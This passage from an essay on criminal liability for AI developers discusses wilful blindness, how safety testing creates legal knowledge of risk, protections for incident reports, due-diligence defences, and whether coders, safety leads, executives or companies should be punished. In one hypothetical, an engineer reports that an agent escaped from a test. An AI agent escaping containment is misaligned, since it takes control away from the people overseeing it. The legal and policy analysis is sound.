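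Elish was writing about operators, but a junior developer can end up in the same position. Her manager can have her sign the approval form while keeping control of the budget, the schedule and the launch date. A nurse interviewed by Dekeseredy and colleagues described something similar in hospitals, where many people contribute to a medication error but the blame "always comes back usually on nursing". The remedy is to require prosecutors to prove from budgets and past decisions that a developer had real power over the release before she can be convicted, since a signature alone is very weak evidence of that power.

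### When a test creates guilty knowledge

A safety test can make an engineer guilty by making her aware of a risk, even if the machine stays the same. If nobody had given the van engineer the rain report, she would have been negligent at worst.

An engineer who would repair any fault a test found is legally safer if she tests the van, because testing makes a death less likely and shows that she was careful. The result puts her at legal risk only if she expects to release the van anyway, or if she will have to keep working on it after somebody else decides to release it.

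Real tests are seldom so clear. Suppose testers find 200 faults in an AI agent and the team can repair 180 before the launch. The engineer who approves it now knows about 20 remaining faults that she might never have heard about without the testing. The Model Penal Code protects her if the remaining risk is small or she had a good reason to accept it. But jurors who have just seen photographs of a victim may concentrate on the unrepaired fault that caused the harm, and her lawyer will have to keep reminding them that the team repaired 180 others.

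Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts have long treated some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The US Supreme Court described the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which it borrowed the criminal rule. A person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Global-Tech's subsidiary had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. A developer who orders an outside safety review but hides from the reviewers the tools that make an agent dangerous does much the same.

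The doctrine of wilful blindness does not cover an engineer who cancels a test to save money and honestly believes it would have found nothing. It also adds little where recklessness is enough to convict, because a developer who strongly suspects a danger but releases the system anyway is probably reckless. It matters most for offences that require knowledge, such as some forms of aiding and abetting. A legal duty to run specified tests would be more useful against ordinary neglect, since a prosecutor would only have to prove that a company or a named manager had skipped one.

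Engineers may also fear that their own reports will be used to prosecute them. The Danish aviation law protects reports only of events that did not end in an accident or a serious incident, so it does not help a pilot who has just crashed. A similar law for AI could protect an engineer who reports that an agent escaped from a test and harmed nobody. Prosecutors could not use her report against her, but it would still warn everyone who read it. If a colleague then repeated the test without new precautions, the report would help prove that the colleague was reckless.

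Kentucky went further in March 2024 by giving health workers immunity from prosecution for harm caused by a health-related act or omission, with exceptions that include wilful and malicious conduct. This immunity covers the mistake itself as well as the report of it, which seems too generous to extend to a company that can choose how much risk to take with other people's lives. Many American states have also let companies keep environmental audits out of court. These privileges, which Arlen and Kraakman thought flawed, can keep a victim from seeing the best evidence of what the company knew. Laws against retaliation, such as the one in California's Senate Bill 53, forbid employers to sack an employee who reports a danger, but do not stop a prosecutor from charging her.

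A due-diligence defence gives developers a reason to keep records. If a defendant can escape conviction by showing that she took reasonable precautions, her test results become her best evidence. Park's defence of powerlessness and Slabe's proposed company offence both work this way. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes a similar argument about civil liability. Developers of very powerful AI would have to show that it was safe enough to qualify for protection, which would give them a reason to document their work.

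Developers may produce paperwork instead of taking precautions. Krook expects them to argue that they followed accepted professional practice, but says that the practice must itself withstand "logical scrutiny". A court could apply this by asking whether the system could have failed the test. Extensive documentation about driving in dry weather would not help the van engineer. Krook would also allow the defence that a user broke the safeguards only if the attack was sophisticated. A company should expect somebody to exploit an easy way round its safeguards.

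An individual should bear a lighter burden of proof than a company. English law often requires a defendant only to produce some evidence for a defence, which the prosecutor must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. Under this rule, an engineer who has left the company could point to emails she remembers sending, and the prosecutor would have to get them from the company's servers.

### Coder, safety lead, executive or company

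| Who faces punishment | What they usually know | Power over the release | Main risk of threatening them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | Their own component | Can refuse their own work | Scapegoating and departures |
| Safety lead | Test results for the whole system | Often only advice | Fewer or easier tests |
| Executive | What staff report upwards | Can delay or cancel | Avoiding written warnings |
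| Company | Whatever its staff and records can reveal | Complete | Not looking for faults |

The company should pay for the harm even if nobody was careless, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend. It has the money and makes most of the profit. Victims could then be compensated without waiting for a prosecutor to find a guilty engineer. The company should pay less for faults that it finds and reports before anyone is hurt, because otherwise it has the incentive Arlen identified to avoid looking for them.

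Prison sentences are best aimed at executives who can stop a release. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, calls managers, even those who commit no crimes themselves, prime targets for incentives to control corporate crime because they have leverage over employees. *Keep the Future Human* adds that lawsuits take years and usually end in fines too small to matter to a large AI company. An executive could reasonably be convicted for ignoring a serious warning or for arranging never to receive one, but should not go to prison for every fault in a model. Naming the responsible executive in advance, as British banks do, would leave less room to argue after a release about who was responsible.

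Threatening the safety lead with prosecution is the riskiest choice, because everyone else needs the knowledge she produces and she often cannot act on it herself. If she can go to prison because a manager overruled her, she has good reason to run easier tests or find another job. She should be liable for faking or hiding a result, but for approving a release only if the company has given her a real veto.

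A developer should face prison for building something to cause harm, or for knowingly creating a serious danger and concealing it from the people who could have stopped the release. Ordinary carelessness is better left to code review and company discipline. Imprisoning developers for careless mistakes would mostly punish bad luck, since thousands of programmers make similar mistakes and very few of those mistakes kill anyone.

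These distinctions disappear in a very small company. If two people write the software, test it and decide when to launch it, they both know the software and control its launch, and neither can blame a manager. A large laboratory should have to name someone who has both that knowledge and that control, because it can otherwise divide the work so that nobody does.
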